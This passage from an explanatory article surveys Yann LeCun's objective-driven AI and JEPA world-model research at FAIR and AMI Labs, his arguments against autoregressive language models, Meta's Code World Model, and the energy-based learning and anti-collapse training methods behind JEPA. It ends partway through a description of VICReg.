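# FAIR's objective-driven AI and world-model research program

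## What the program is and the ideas it builds on

Objective-driven AI is Yann LeCun's name for agents that work out what to do while they run. The agent uses a learned model of the world to predict the result of each possible course of action, then takes the one that scores best on objectives its designers wrote. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and in 2013 helped found FAIR, the fundamental AI research laboratory of Facebook (now Meta). From about 2019, he and colleagues there argued that language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would not lead to human-level intelligence, and they built a series of systems to develop this alternative. Since late 2025, the work has continued both at FAIR and at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris start-up that LeCun chairs.

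When someone asks a chatbot how to put a cup on a shelf, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, adds one of the likely ones to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This basic loop never compares one whole answer with another, although today's chatbots often write out long intermediate reasoning first. A robot that follows LeCun's plan starts with a photograph of the cup already on the shelf as its goal. It predicts the outcomes of many sequences of arm movements, picks the sequence whose outcome is closest to the photograph, carries out the beginning of that sequence, takes a new camera image and plans again.

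### Encoders, representations and prediction

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a camera image, into numbers. Those numbers are the input's representation, and the space they lie in is called latent space. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a FAIR paper on robot planning, used an encoder that outputs 1,664 numbers for every patch of 16 by 16 pixels.

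Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each number in an encoder's representation stands for, and it can also make the encoder discard information. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) trained a stack of encoders, each taking its input from the one below, on images of a simulated four-legged ant walking through a maze. They then trained small networks to recover the ant's state from the representations. The ant's position in the maze could be recovered at every level, but its body pose became harder to recover toward the top.

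Encoders can learn without human labels through self-supervised learning, which hides part of the data and trains the network to predict it from the rest. Language models learn the same way by predicting the next token, so any page of text can serve as training material. They are autoregressive, meaning that each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next. AMI Labs, in the statement of purpose on its website, calls the results for language "astonishingly successful". LeCun therefore accepts self-supervised learning but objects to the choice of what to predict.

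LeCun's example is a camera filming the corner of a room. According to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report on his keynote at the ECCV 2026 computer-vision conference, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame holds no information about either. A network that must output every pixel of the next frame therefore puts effort into predicting things it cannot get right. LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which encodes both the visible and the hidden part of the data and predicts the representation of the hidden part. The encoder can then leave out whatever is hard to predict. But it can also give every input the same representation, a failure researchers call collapse, which makes prediction trivial and the result useless.

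### World models and planning

A world model is a function that takes the state of the world and an action and returns the next state. In FAIR's designs the state is a representation, $z_t$, so given an action $a_t$ the model computes $\hat z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t)$. Applying $g$ again to this output with a further action gives $\hat z_{t+2}$. Zholus and colleagues also supply earlier frames and the robot's joint state. Without the action as an input, a predictor can only continue a video and can't be used to work out what would happen if the gripper opened now.

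Other groups use the term "world model" more loosely. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, applies it to *Atlas* (2026), which generates images, video and 3D scenes for people to look at, as well as simulations for robots. According to Fortune (2026), many of today's world-model efforts go back to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber.

The method for acting on such a model, model-predictive control, is much older. Optimal control theorists worked out the ideas behind it in the 1950s and 1960s, using equations that engineers could derive by hand from physics. The controller simulates candidate action sequences, selects the one with the best predicted result, executes only the first step or steps, measures the resulting state, and plans again. Replanning makes an imperfect model usable because each new plan starts from a measured state instead of a prediction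 that may be wrong.

Zholus and colleagues follow this recipe with a model that learned from robot recordings. At each time step their planner solves

$$a^{*}_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \left\| \hat z_{t+H}(a_{t:t+H-1}) - z_g \right\|_1$$

Here $z_g$ is the representation of the goal photograph, $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between two vectors. The planner searches for the actions that the model predicts will make the scene most like the photograph. For the search they used the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps those that come closest to the goal, draws a new batch around them and repeats. Zhang and colleagues used gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the actions that reduce the distance to the goal. With either method, a new task needs only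 a new goal image and no further training.

These agents differ from chatbots mainly in that they search over alternatives and rank them with an explicit objective. The word "autoregressive" separates the two less clearly, because a world model that simulates ten steps also feeds its own predictions back in, and errors build up. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason why long plans are hard, and Zholus and colleagues trained their model partly on its own output to limit these errors.

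### Smarter and safer: two claims

LeCun claims that agents of this kind would be both more intelligent and safer than language models. The two claims need different evidence, and a result that supports one may not support the other.

eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* reports that LeCun told WIRED that the idea of extending language models to human-level intelligence is "complete nonsense". He accepts that they are useful, and The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they "are becoming really good at generating code". In the ECCV keynote, he proposed judging intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn that way. By that measure, a high exam score after enormous amounts of training is little evidence of intelligence.

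Even if language models stall short of human level, that would not show that planning agents can reach it. LeCun's claim that they can needs results from the agents themselves, preferably on tasks where another method was tested under the same conditions. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, researchers trained V-JEPA 2, FAIR's June 2025 system, on more than one million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. Afterward, it picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a lot about the physical world by watching video, but it does not show whether the agent does better than one directed by a language model.

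In a February 2025 talk in Paris, which Language Log transcribes, LeCun called for AI systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training that developers use to shape a language model's conduct. In his plan, designers add fixed terms called guardrails to the objective, and the planner avoids actions whose predicted results violate them. He told Newsweek, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, that one can give such systems goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals".

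A test of the guardrails should check whether the written objective captures what people care about and whether the world model predicts violations before they happen. A robot's success rate at grasping a cup does not measure either of these. The goal should also conflict with the guardrail, because the test shows little if the agent can reach its goal without the guardrail restricting it.

Read literally, "by construction" is too strong. Zholus and colleagues ran world models of several sizes with the same objective, the same kind of goal image and the same planning settings. Only models with two billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed after a grasp, and smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. The architecture ensures that the agent searches for actions with a low *predicted* cost, but whether it accomplishes the goal depends on how well it predicts and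 searches.

Zhang and colleagues' work raises a related worry, though they do not discuss it as a safety matter. In one of their simulated environments, a distractor drifts on its own and occasionally jumps to a random place. The higher levels of their model retained the agent's position but gradually lost the distractor's, which is hard to predict far ahead. This helps a planner that needs to ignore clutter, but it would be a defect if the unpredictable object were a person, because a guardrail can refer only to what the representation still contains. The lowest level did keep the distractor's position, so a designer who knew to do so could place the guardrail there.

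### From FAIR to AMI Labs

The main dates are these:

- 2022: LeCun published a position paper that laid out a complete agent around a world model and proposed JEPA as the way to train one.
- 2023 to 2025: FAIR applied JEPA to still images in 2023 (I-JEPA), to video in 2024 (V-JEPA) and to robot planning in 2025 (V-JEPA 2), the same order that *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for engineering and space operations, gives for the approach. Other FAIR researchers tried moving language itself into latent space.
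- November 2025: LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta. By mid-December, Smith (2025) reported, he was in talks to fund AMI Labs.
- December 2025: LeCun and several engineers who went on to join AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, a model for images and text with 1.6 billion parameters, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*.
- March 2026: AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos' investment office among the investors.
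- October 2026: *H-JEPA* came out of AMI Labs and *RoboJEPA* out of FAIR within a few days of each other.

The name "AMI" predates the start-up AMI Labs. In the Paris talk, LeCun, then still at Meta, said that his colleagues there used "AMI" instead of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because human intelligence is itself quite specialized, and that they pronounced it like the French word for friend. AMI Labs' statement of purpose contains almost the same aims he listed in the talk, including world models learned from the senses, planning, and safety by design.

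Several senior people at AMI had also worked at FAIR. French Tech Journal's staff list includes Michael Rabbat, formerly director of FAIR's Montreal laboratory and now vice-president for world models, and Pascale Fung, a former senior director at FAIR who leads research and innovation. Saining Xie, the chief science officer, previously worked at FAIR and Google DeepMind. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, also worked at FAIR and co-founded Nabla, a medical software company that became AMI's first announced partner. In October 2026, French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) added Mahmoud Assran, lead author of FAIR's 2023 image paper and of the V-JEPA 2 paper.

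AMI Labs has so far released research but no product. LeMagIT noted that when the company raised its money, it had neither a product nor a research result of its own. LeBrun warned at the time that a company starting from fundamental research could not release something in three months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). LeCun, however, told WIRED that the first models would come "quickly" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, Rabbat told a conference panel that the company was in a "research and building phase", if ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated digest of a TechCrunch article, is accurate.

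*H-JEPA* followed in October, with code, and all five of its authors list AMI as an affiliation. It stacks world models so that upper levels plan coarsely over long stretches of time and give subgoals to the levels below. In the ant maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning, but this was in a simulator with a fixed camera. The three-level version did poorly on a block-pushing task, and the researchers think this was probably because the recorded episodes were too short to train it properly. They used real-robot recordings to check the quality of plans offline, but did not run a robot.

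FAIR has continued its world-model research without LeCun. Eleven of *RoboJEPA*'s twelve authors, including Assran, give FAIR at Meta as their affiliation, though French Tech Journal counts the paper among AMI's. The team trained predictors of up to eight billion parameters, by their account the largest for any JEPA, on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. In more than 50,000 planning episodes on real and simulated arms, success rose with model size. The team released all the trained models and the code for training them and running them on robots.

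## LeCun's case against autoregressive language models

In an on-stage interview in July 2025, LeCun said that he uses language models himself and that they are a dead end only for people who want to reach human-level AI (transcribed in Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). In Paris in 2026, he repeated this view and granted that language models handle sequences of symbols well (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He also repeated the view in the ECCV keynote, in Seoul and on X.

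LeCun objects to autoregressive language models for four reasons: errors accumulate as an answer grows, the network uses the same computation on every token however hard the question is, text contains too little data, and a model that learns from text has no contact with the physical world. Separately, he argues that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives to satisfy.

### Compounding errors

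In the slides of a 2023 talk at MIT, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, drew all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a small subtree inside it. Every new token is a chance to step outside the subtree. If that chance is $e$ at each token, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

For $e = 0.01$, this gives a 37% chance of a correct answer at 100 tokens and a 0.004% chance at 1,000 tokens (about a page and a half of text). An even chance requires an error rate of about 0.0007 per token at 1,000 tokens and a tenth of that at 10,000. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

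The formula holds only if the chance of an error is the same at every token, whatever came before. LeCun (2025) added a note that it assumes independent errors when he showed it again at New York University in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*. The formula also requires, as in the tree picture, that an answer that has left the correct subtree can never return to it.

Some tasks do work like that. A model that copies a list of account numbers and gets one digit wrong has failed, whatever it writes next. But a model that works through a problem can write a wrong step, notice it and correct it. Suppose it goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each correct step and recovers with probability 0.1 at each wrong one. In the long run, moves from right to wrong must balance moves from wrong to right. If $\pi$ is the share of correct steps, then

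$$0.01\,\pi = 0.1\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{0.1}{0.11} \approx 0.91$$

The share of answers on a correct step settles near 91% within a few dozen steps, so a 10,000-step answer is as likely to end on a correct step as a 100-step one. If the model never recovers from a mistake, the share eventually falls to zero, which is LeCun's result. These numbers are illustrative. How often a real model recovers depends on whether something alerts it to the mistake, such as a failed test when it writes code.

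*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal version of LeCun's argument, assumes that a model cannot recover from its errors. The researchers count an output as acceptable if its distance from a reference output is small enough, and they assume that adding tokens to two sequences never brings them closer together. For code, they suggest using the number of failed tests as the distance. The assumption is doubtful there, because a Python program can redefine a faulty function further down and then pass tests it would otherwise have failed.

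Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the constant error rate instead. They separate key tokens, which depend on distant text or outside knowledge, from the rest, which grammar and the nearby words largely determine. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, their formula is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text are key. If the error rate on key tokens is 0.01 and the others are almost always right, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 40% of the time, against 0.004% under LeCun's formula. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, the probability still falls exponentially with length, to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. To avoid that exponential decline, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the answer. They hypothesize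 that it does, but they have not fitted their formula to data, and they call the work "a synthesis, not a derivation".

Errors can also compound faster than LeCun's formula predicts. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models repetitive tasks with one exact answer at every step and measured how often they got the whole sequence right. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short sequences and then dropped to zero around a characteristic length, whereas independent errors would have produced a smooth exponential decline. The researchers model this as an error rate per step that rises as the sequence gets longer.

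Length alone does not make an answer wrong. LeCun's worry is well founded for long, exact tasks that a model does without checking its work, but much weaker when the model can check and backtrack.

### The same computation for every token

A language model produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers. In the July 2025 interview, LeCun said a model that must answer a yes-or-no question in one word spends the same computation on an easy question as on a very hard one, whereas people think longer about hard questions. A planning agent can keep searching for as long as the problem requires.

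This is a fair description of a model that has to answer at once. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering runs another pass for each token it writes, and each pass can draw on everything written so far. If it writes 10,000 tokens before answering "yes", it has used thousands of times more computation on the question than a model that answers at once.

LeCun addressed this reply in his ECCV keynote. According to 雷峰网, he said that language models compensate for the limit by generating many more tokens than the answer needs, but maintained that no reasoning happens inside the network at the moment it produces a token. In the 2025 interview, he objected that people mostly reason by imagining scenarios in a mental model, without writing anything down. He made an exception for mathematics and perhaps coding, the fields where he now grants that language models do well. Researchers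 at FAIR have also tried to move a language model's reasoning out of words and into latent space.

Developers can add search to a language model too. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer, which raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They also cite Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree. It raised the success rate of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, from 4% to 74% on a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24. Both methods compare alternatives, which a language model's basic loop does not do. LeCun's demand that a system search for its answer is therefore no reason to give up autoregressive models. His stronger argument is that the search should run in a learned model of the world, which matters most for problems that nobody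 can work out on paper.

### Text against vision

LeCun's data argument compares what a language model reads with what a child sees. On his 2025 slides, the text side is 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, which he estimates would take a person 450,000 years to read. The child's side is 16,000 waking hours in the first four years of life, during which two million optic nerve fibers each carry about one byte per second:

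$$3\times10^{13} \times 3 \approx 0.9\times10^{14} \text{ bytes of text}$$

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.15\times10^{14} \text{ bytes of vision}$$

In its translation of the ECCV keynote, 雷峰网 puts the child's waking hours at 60,000, which must be a mistake because four years contain only about 35,000 hours. The figure is again 16,000 in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese account of an interview from late 2026. In that interview, LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

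The arithmetic is right, but a byte count is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What the eye receives changes little from one moment to the next, and much of it is the unpredictable detail that LeCun wants an encoder to discard.

The amount of visual data also cannot explain the whole gap between AI systems and children. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and it cannot do most of what a four-year-old can. A child also moves, touches things and looks where it wants to, and internet video offers none of this. LeCun partly addresses this point in the keynote, noting that babies can hardly affect anything before about three months, yet by then they have begun to tell living things from objects. He therefore thinks that much early learning must come from watching. But he also says that babies follow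 faces almost from birth, which suggests that some of what a child can do does not come from data at all.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to training on text alone. An autoregressive model can work on other data, and LeCun's slides say that tokens may represent image patches or segments of speech. To extend the argument to the architecture, he needs his further claim that predicting every detail of an image or video does not work.

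### Mathematics, code and driving in 2026

LeCun's 2023 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things autoregressive language models were not good for. By the ECCV keynote of September 2026, he accepted that AI writes code, does mathematics, passes the bar exam and wins mathematical olympiads, so he has given up his earlier position on mathematics.

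In October 2026 he explained these successes to an audience in Seoul, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relays a Korea Herald report. He said that predicting the next word works well for coding and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, whereas most real-world information is much harder to predict. He gave this explanation after the fact, and it works better for routine code than for new mathematics, because nobody can predict the steps of an undiscovered proof.

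A much harder case for LeCun came in November. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is among the most famous open problems in mathematics. The announcement does not verify the proof, and Alpoge's part in the work makes it hard to tell how much Claude could have done alone. But one wrong step can invalidate a proof. If this one holds up, a language model helped produce a long piece of correct reasoning, which should be nearly impossible if errors accumulated as LeCun's formula predicts and nobody could repair them.

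Elon Musk took the announcement as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on X that there is still no level-5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere without human help, although a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot can come close to doing what an eight-year-old does with no prior training. He has made this comparison since at least 2023 and ties it to Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that some tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easy for computers, while things any animal can do are hard for them.

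NDTV quotes one reply that the teenager has had 17 years of training, not 20 hours. LeCun can accept this, because he thinks the teenager learns a model of the world during those years. Another reply is that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, whether or not they count as level 5. In the keynote, LeCun said that the cars closest to full autonomy depend more on extensive engineering, including explicit world models, than on imitating human drivers. If he is right, driving is some evidence that an agent needs a world model, though engineers built these models by hand rather than training them as he proposes.

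The lack of capable household robots is a fair objection to Musk's claim, but it does not favor LeCun's approach over others, because no JEPA agent can drive a car or clear a dinner table either. In the same keynote, LeCun defined intelligence as the ability to invent new skills for new problems. The results in mathematics complicate his case under that definition, because a system that helps prove an unsolved theorem has some of that ability. His better argument is about the range of such a system's abilities, since it may be of little use in a kitchen.

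### Code World Model

FAIR has also tested whether an autoregressive language model can learn a world model. In September 2025, its code generation team released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model. Meta classes it as autoregressive in *Code World Model (CWM)*, the description that accompanies the download.

*CWM* (2025) describes a model meant to learn what programs do, as well as what their source code looks like. The researchers ran Python functions, recorded the local variables after each line, and turned the recordings from more than 120 million functions into training text. Each line of code is an action, and the values of the variables are the state. If x is 3 and the next line is "v = x + 1", the model has to predict that v will be 4. This makes it a world model whose state is text instead of a learned vector.

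The team also collected 3 million sessions in which AI agents edited files, ran commands and tried to fix bugs. They kept sessions where the agent failed because they wanted the model to learn how a computer responds to commands, whether or not the commands solve the problem.

The finished model solved 65.8% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified when the team had it generate several candidate fixes in parallel and submitted one based on a ranking. With a single attempt per problem it solved 53.9%, according to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, so generating and ranking several candidates added about 12 points. The effect of the execution traces cannot be separated out from these scores, since the model also went through ordinary pre-training and extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). HaltEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a program will finish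 running, is a more direct measure. The Decoder's *Meta's Code "World Model" aims to close the gap* reports that the model was 94% accurate on that test.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, examined where the model's simulation of programs fails. The model scored 85.0% on CruxEval-O, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the output of short Python programs. FAIR had reported 94.3%, but may have prompted the model differently. Most of the failures in Rahmani's test involved strings (pieces of text). Rahmani then tested programs that nested simple operations inside one another. With five nested operations on non-string data, such as numbers and lists, the model got all 70 programs right. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% with two nested operations to 25% with five.

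On the string operations, errors compounded faster than LeCun's formula predicts. The model got each operation right about 95% of the time on its own, so a sequence of five should have succeeded about 79% of the time if the errors were independent. Rahmani attributes the difference to tokenization. The same characters can be split into different tokens depending on the surrounding text, so the model may fail to find a separator that is there. A learned representation of the state might avoid this problem.

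His other experiment tested whether Code World Model failed on long programs because it wrote the wrong commands or because it computed the wrong states. Each line of these programs reassigned five variables in a new order, and the model had to report their final values after up to 128 lines. On its own, it did badly beyond 64 lines, and GPT-5, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2025, also got worse as programs grew longer. Usually Code World Model had written a command that was not in the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step and asked only for the resulting state, its accuracy was still 90% after 128 lines. If errors were independent, that would mean about one wrong state in 1,200 steps. In a planning agent, the search supplies the actions and the model predicts the resulting states, which Code World Model did well here.

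Autoregression therefore does not prevent a network from learning a world model, at least for programs. LeCun said in the 2025 interview that intelligence could be grounded in a virtual reality, so a Python interpreter is a reasonable test. But he also wanted that reality to provide far more information than text does, and an execution trace is text. Programs are also an easy case, because Python gives the exact value of every variable, while a robot's camera captures only part of its surroundings and does not identify what matters.

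Writing out the state after every line also takes many tokens. On HumanEval, another set of short programming problems, 4.1% of Rahmani's runs hit the 8,000-token limit before finishing. The FAIR team hopes that later versions will jump ahead to a distant line without simulating those in between, or learn abstract representations of a program's state. Both ideas are close to what LeCun wants from a JEPA.

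## Energy-based models and self-supervised learning before JEPA

LeCun's alternative to predicting tokens or pixels grew out of older work on energy-based models. Such a model takes two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and returns a number $F(x, y)$, the energy, which is low when they fit together and higher when they do not. If $x$ is a video clip, $y$ might be a proposed continuation. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes inference as holding $x$ fixed and searching for the $y$ with the lowest energy.

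$$y^{*} = \arg\min_{y} F(x, y)$$

A robot that plans toward a goal photograph works the same way. The candidates are sequences of arm movements, and the energy is the predicted distance to the photograph. Training is a separate step, in which developers adjust the network's weights to minimize a loss. A good loss shapes the energy function so that the later search finds good answers.

### Energies and probabilities

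A formula from statistical physics converts energies into probabilities, with $\beta$ a positive constant:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\beta F(x,y)}}{\int e^{-\beta F(x,y')}\,dy'}$$

The denominator, called the partition function, adds up a term for every possible answer. A language model can compute this sum because it chooses from a fixed vocabulary, though even that was once difficult. According to LeCun and colleagues, the researchers who built an early neural language model in 2003 had to approximate the sum and train on a cluster of computers. The sum over all possible images can't be computed because there are too many of them. The number of possible 256-by-256-pixel color images, with 256 levels for each of three colors, has more than 470,000 digits.

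Many applications do not need the sum that turns energies into probabilities. A robot choosing whether to steer left, right or straight ahead only needs the best option to have the lowest energy, whatever the exact values. LeCun and colleagues therefore advised against using probabilities wherever an application can do without them.

Energies come in arbitrary units, so adding the energies of two separately trained networks does not give a meaningful total. This matters for objective-driven AI because a planner in LeCun's design has to add several costs. If one network scores progress on a task and another scores danger to bystanders, the designers must decide how to weigh progress against danger, because training does not settle it.

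### Several possible futures

An energy function can give a low value to many answers at once. For example, both "mouse" and "bird" fit after "the cat ate the". A network that outputs one prediction can't express this. It learns to predict the average of all the plausible outcomes, as LeCun's lecture slides *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022) explain.

LeCun's example is a car that approaches a fork in the road. Call its later position $-1$ if it takes the left branch and $+1$ if it takes the right, and suppose that each happens half the time. A network that always guesses $g$ has an average squared error of

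$$\tfrac{1}{2}(g+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(g-1)^2 = g^2 + 1$$

The best guess is $g = 0$, between the two branches, where the car never goes. If the network outputs pixels, the same averaging produces a faint car on each branch. FAIR's early attempts to predict video pixel by pixel gave blurry frames because, under squared error, the best value for each pixel is the mean of all the values it might take.

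A latent variable, an input that nobody observes and the model has to infer, solves the problem at the fork. (Earlier formulas used $z$ for a representation. Here it is the latent variable.) The energy now depends on three things, and the model keeps the value of $z$ that fits best:

$$F(x, y) = \min_{z} E(x, y, z)$$

Let $z = 0$ stand for the left branch and $z = 1$ for the right, and let $E$ be the squared distance between the car's actual position and the end of the branch that $z$ selects. For a car on the left branch, $E$ is 0 with $z = 0$ and 4 with $z = 1$, so $F$, the lower of the two, is 0. A car on the right branch also gets $F = 0$. For a car halfway between the branches, $E$ is 1 with either value of $z$, so $F = 1$. Both real futures now have lower energy than their average. Before the outcome is known, the model can list possible futures by trying each value of $z$.

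In real video, however, $z$ would also have to describe every leaf that moves in the wind. In March 2021, LeCun and FAIR researcher Ishan Misra wrote in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* that models of this kind had not yet matched joint-embedding architectures. These encode $x$ and $y$ separately and use the distance between the two representations as the energy, so the encoder of $y$ can leave out the leaves. A year later LeCun combined latent variables with joint embedding in JEPA, whose predictor can take a latent variable as an extra input.

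Blurry predictions are a reason to avoid predicting one average future, but they do not rule out working in pixels. Today's video generators produce sharp frames because they sample one possible future at a time. LeCun's objection that predicting pixels wastes effort on irrelevant detail still applies to them.

### Collapse

Lowering the energy of matching pairs is easy but not enough. The 2006 tutorial shows why with a toy problem, for which LeCun and colleagues drew 200 values of $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and set $y = x^2$. First they trained a network to output $y$ directly, with the distance between its output and $y$ as the energy. This worked because the network has only one output for each $x$, so moving it toward the right answer moves it away from other answers.

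In one experiment, $x$ went through one network and $y$ through another, and the distance between the two outputs was the energy. Within nine passes through the data, the energy was close to zero for every pair, right or wrong, because the two networks had learned to ignore their inputs and output the same thing. This gives a perfect training score, but the model can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

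LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sorted the common architectures by this risk:

- A network that makes a single prediction cannot collapse.
- A model with a latent variable can collapse if the variable holds too much information. If $z$ is as large as $y$, the model can copy $z$ to its output and fit anything.
- An autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, can collapse if it compresses too little, because it may learn to copy every input, including nonsense.
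- A joint-embedding architecture can collapse if its encoders keep too little information, as in the toy problem.

JEPA uses both joint embedding and a latent variable, so it can fail if its representations carry too little information or its latent variable carries too much.

### Contrastive training

The older cure is to show the model wrong pairs as well and raise their energy. In the early 1990s LeCun's group built Siamese networks, two copies of one network with shared weights, to verify signatures. The copies learned to give similar outputs for two inputs that belong together and different outputs for two that do not. In 2006 Raia Hadsell, Sumit Chopra and LeCun trained such networks on unlabeled data with a loss that, for a matching pair $(x, y)$ and a wrong partner $\hat y$, has the form

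$$L = F(x, y)^2 + \max\bigl(0,\; m - F(x, \hat y)\bigr)^2$$

The first term pulls the matching pair together, and the second pushes the wrong pair apart until its energy reaches the margin $m$. A collapsed network has a loss of zero on the first term but $m^2$ on the second. When LeCun and colleagues added such a contrastive term to their toy problem, the energy function took the right shape.

InfoNCE, a loss from 2018 that many later methods use, compares the right answer with $K$ wrong ones at once:

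$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-F(x,y)}}{e^{-F(x,y)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-F(x,\hat y_k)}}$$

This is the earlier probability formula with a short list of candidates in place of all possible answers. The model has to pick the right answer from the list. If it has collapsed and gives 256 candidates the same energy, it does no better than chance, and its loss is $\log 256 \approx 5.5$. Training pushes up the energy of low-energy wrong answers most strongly, since those are the ones the model might confuse with the right one.

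In 2006 LeCun recommended contrastive losses, which rely on wrong examples. By 2021 he and Misra thought them very inefficient for images, because images can differ in so many ways that hardly any set of wrong examples covers them all. In the 2022 paper he wrote that, in the worst case, the number of wrong examples may grow exponentially with the dimension of the representation. If a model needed one wrong example for every combination of "higher" and "lower" across the representation's components, it would need 4 examples for 2 components, about a million for 20, and about $10^{77}$ for 256.

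Actual systems are far from that worst case. SimCLR, a contrastive method from 2020, uses the other images in the training batch as wrong examples, and a few thousand are enough to learn good representations. A possible reason, from the 2006 tutorial, is that a less flexible energy function needs fewer corrections to take the right shape. A network applies the same weights to every image, so a correction for one wrong pair affects many others.

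Contrastive training also has smaller practical drawbacks. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, found that SimCLR lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy when the batch shrank to 256 images, while their method, which uses no wrong pairs, lost almost nothing. LeCun wrote in his 2022 slides that contrastive joint embedding works only for small embeddings, of about 256 numbers.

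### Regularized training

The alternative is to limit how much of the space of possible answers can have low energy. Then lowering the energy of real data raises it elsewhere, without anyone having to choose wrong examples. For instance, if $z$ can take only ten values, at most ten answers can have zero energy for a given $x$.

Sparse coding is an early case. It rebuilds an input $y$ as a combination of learned patterns, the columns of a matrix $W$, and charges for every pattern it uses:

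$$E(y, z) = \|y - Wz\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |z_i|$$

A few edges and textures are enough to build a natural image, but random noise needs a great many patterns, so it gets a high energy without ever appearing in training. LeCun's group also worked on this idea, and Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues presented a version, *Efficient Learning of Sparse Overcomplete Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (2006), at a summer school in Toronto.

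In a joint-embedding architecture the danger is too little information, so the regularizer has to keep the representations informative. Barlow Twins, from FAIR, takes a batch of images and makes two distorted versions of each by cropping, recoloring and blurring. It then computes a table of correlations across the batch, in which $C_{ij}$ compares component $i$ of the first versions' embeddings with component $j$ of the second versions'. The loss is

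$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small when each component has the same value for both versions of an image, and the second is small when different components carry different information. Zbontar and colleagues tested the two sums separately on ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. They froze the trained encoder and fitted a simple classifier to its representations. The classifier named the right category 71.4% of the time when the encoder was trained with both sums, 57.3% with only the first, and 0.1%, which is chance, with only the second.

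### VICReg on a batch of four images

Two months later, *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) split the loss into three terms. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the $d$-dimensional embeddings of the two versions of image $i$ in a batch of $n$ images.

The invariance term measures how far apart the two versions are:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \|u_i - v_i\|^2$$

The variance term charges each component whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1:

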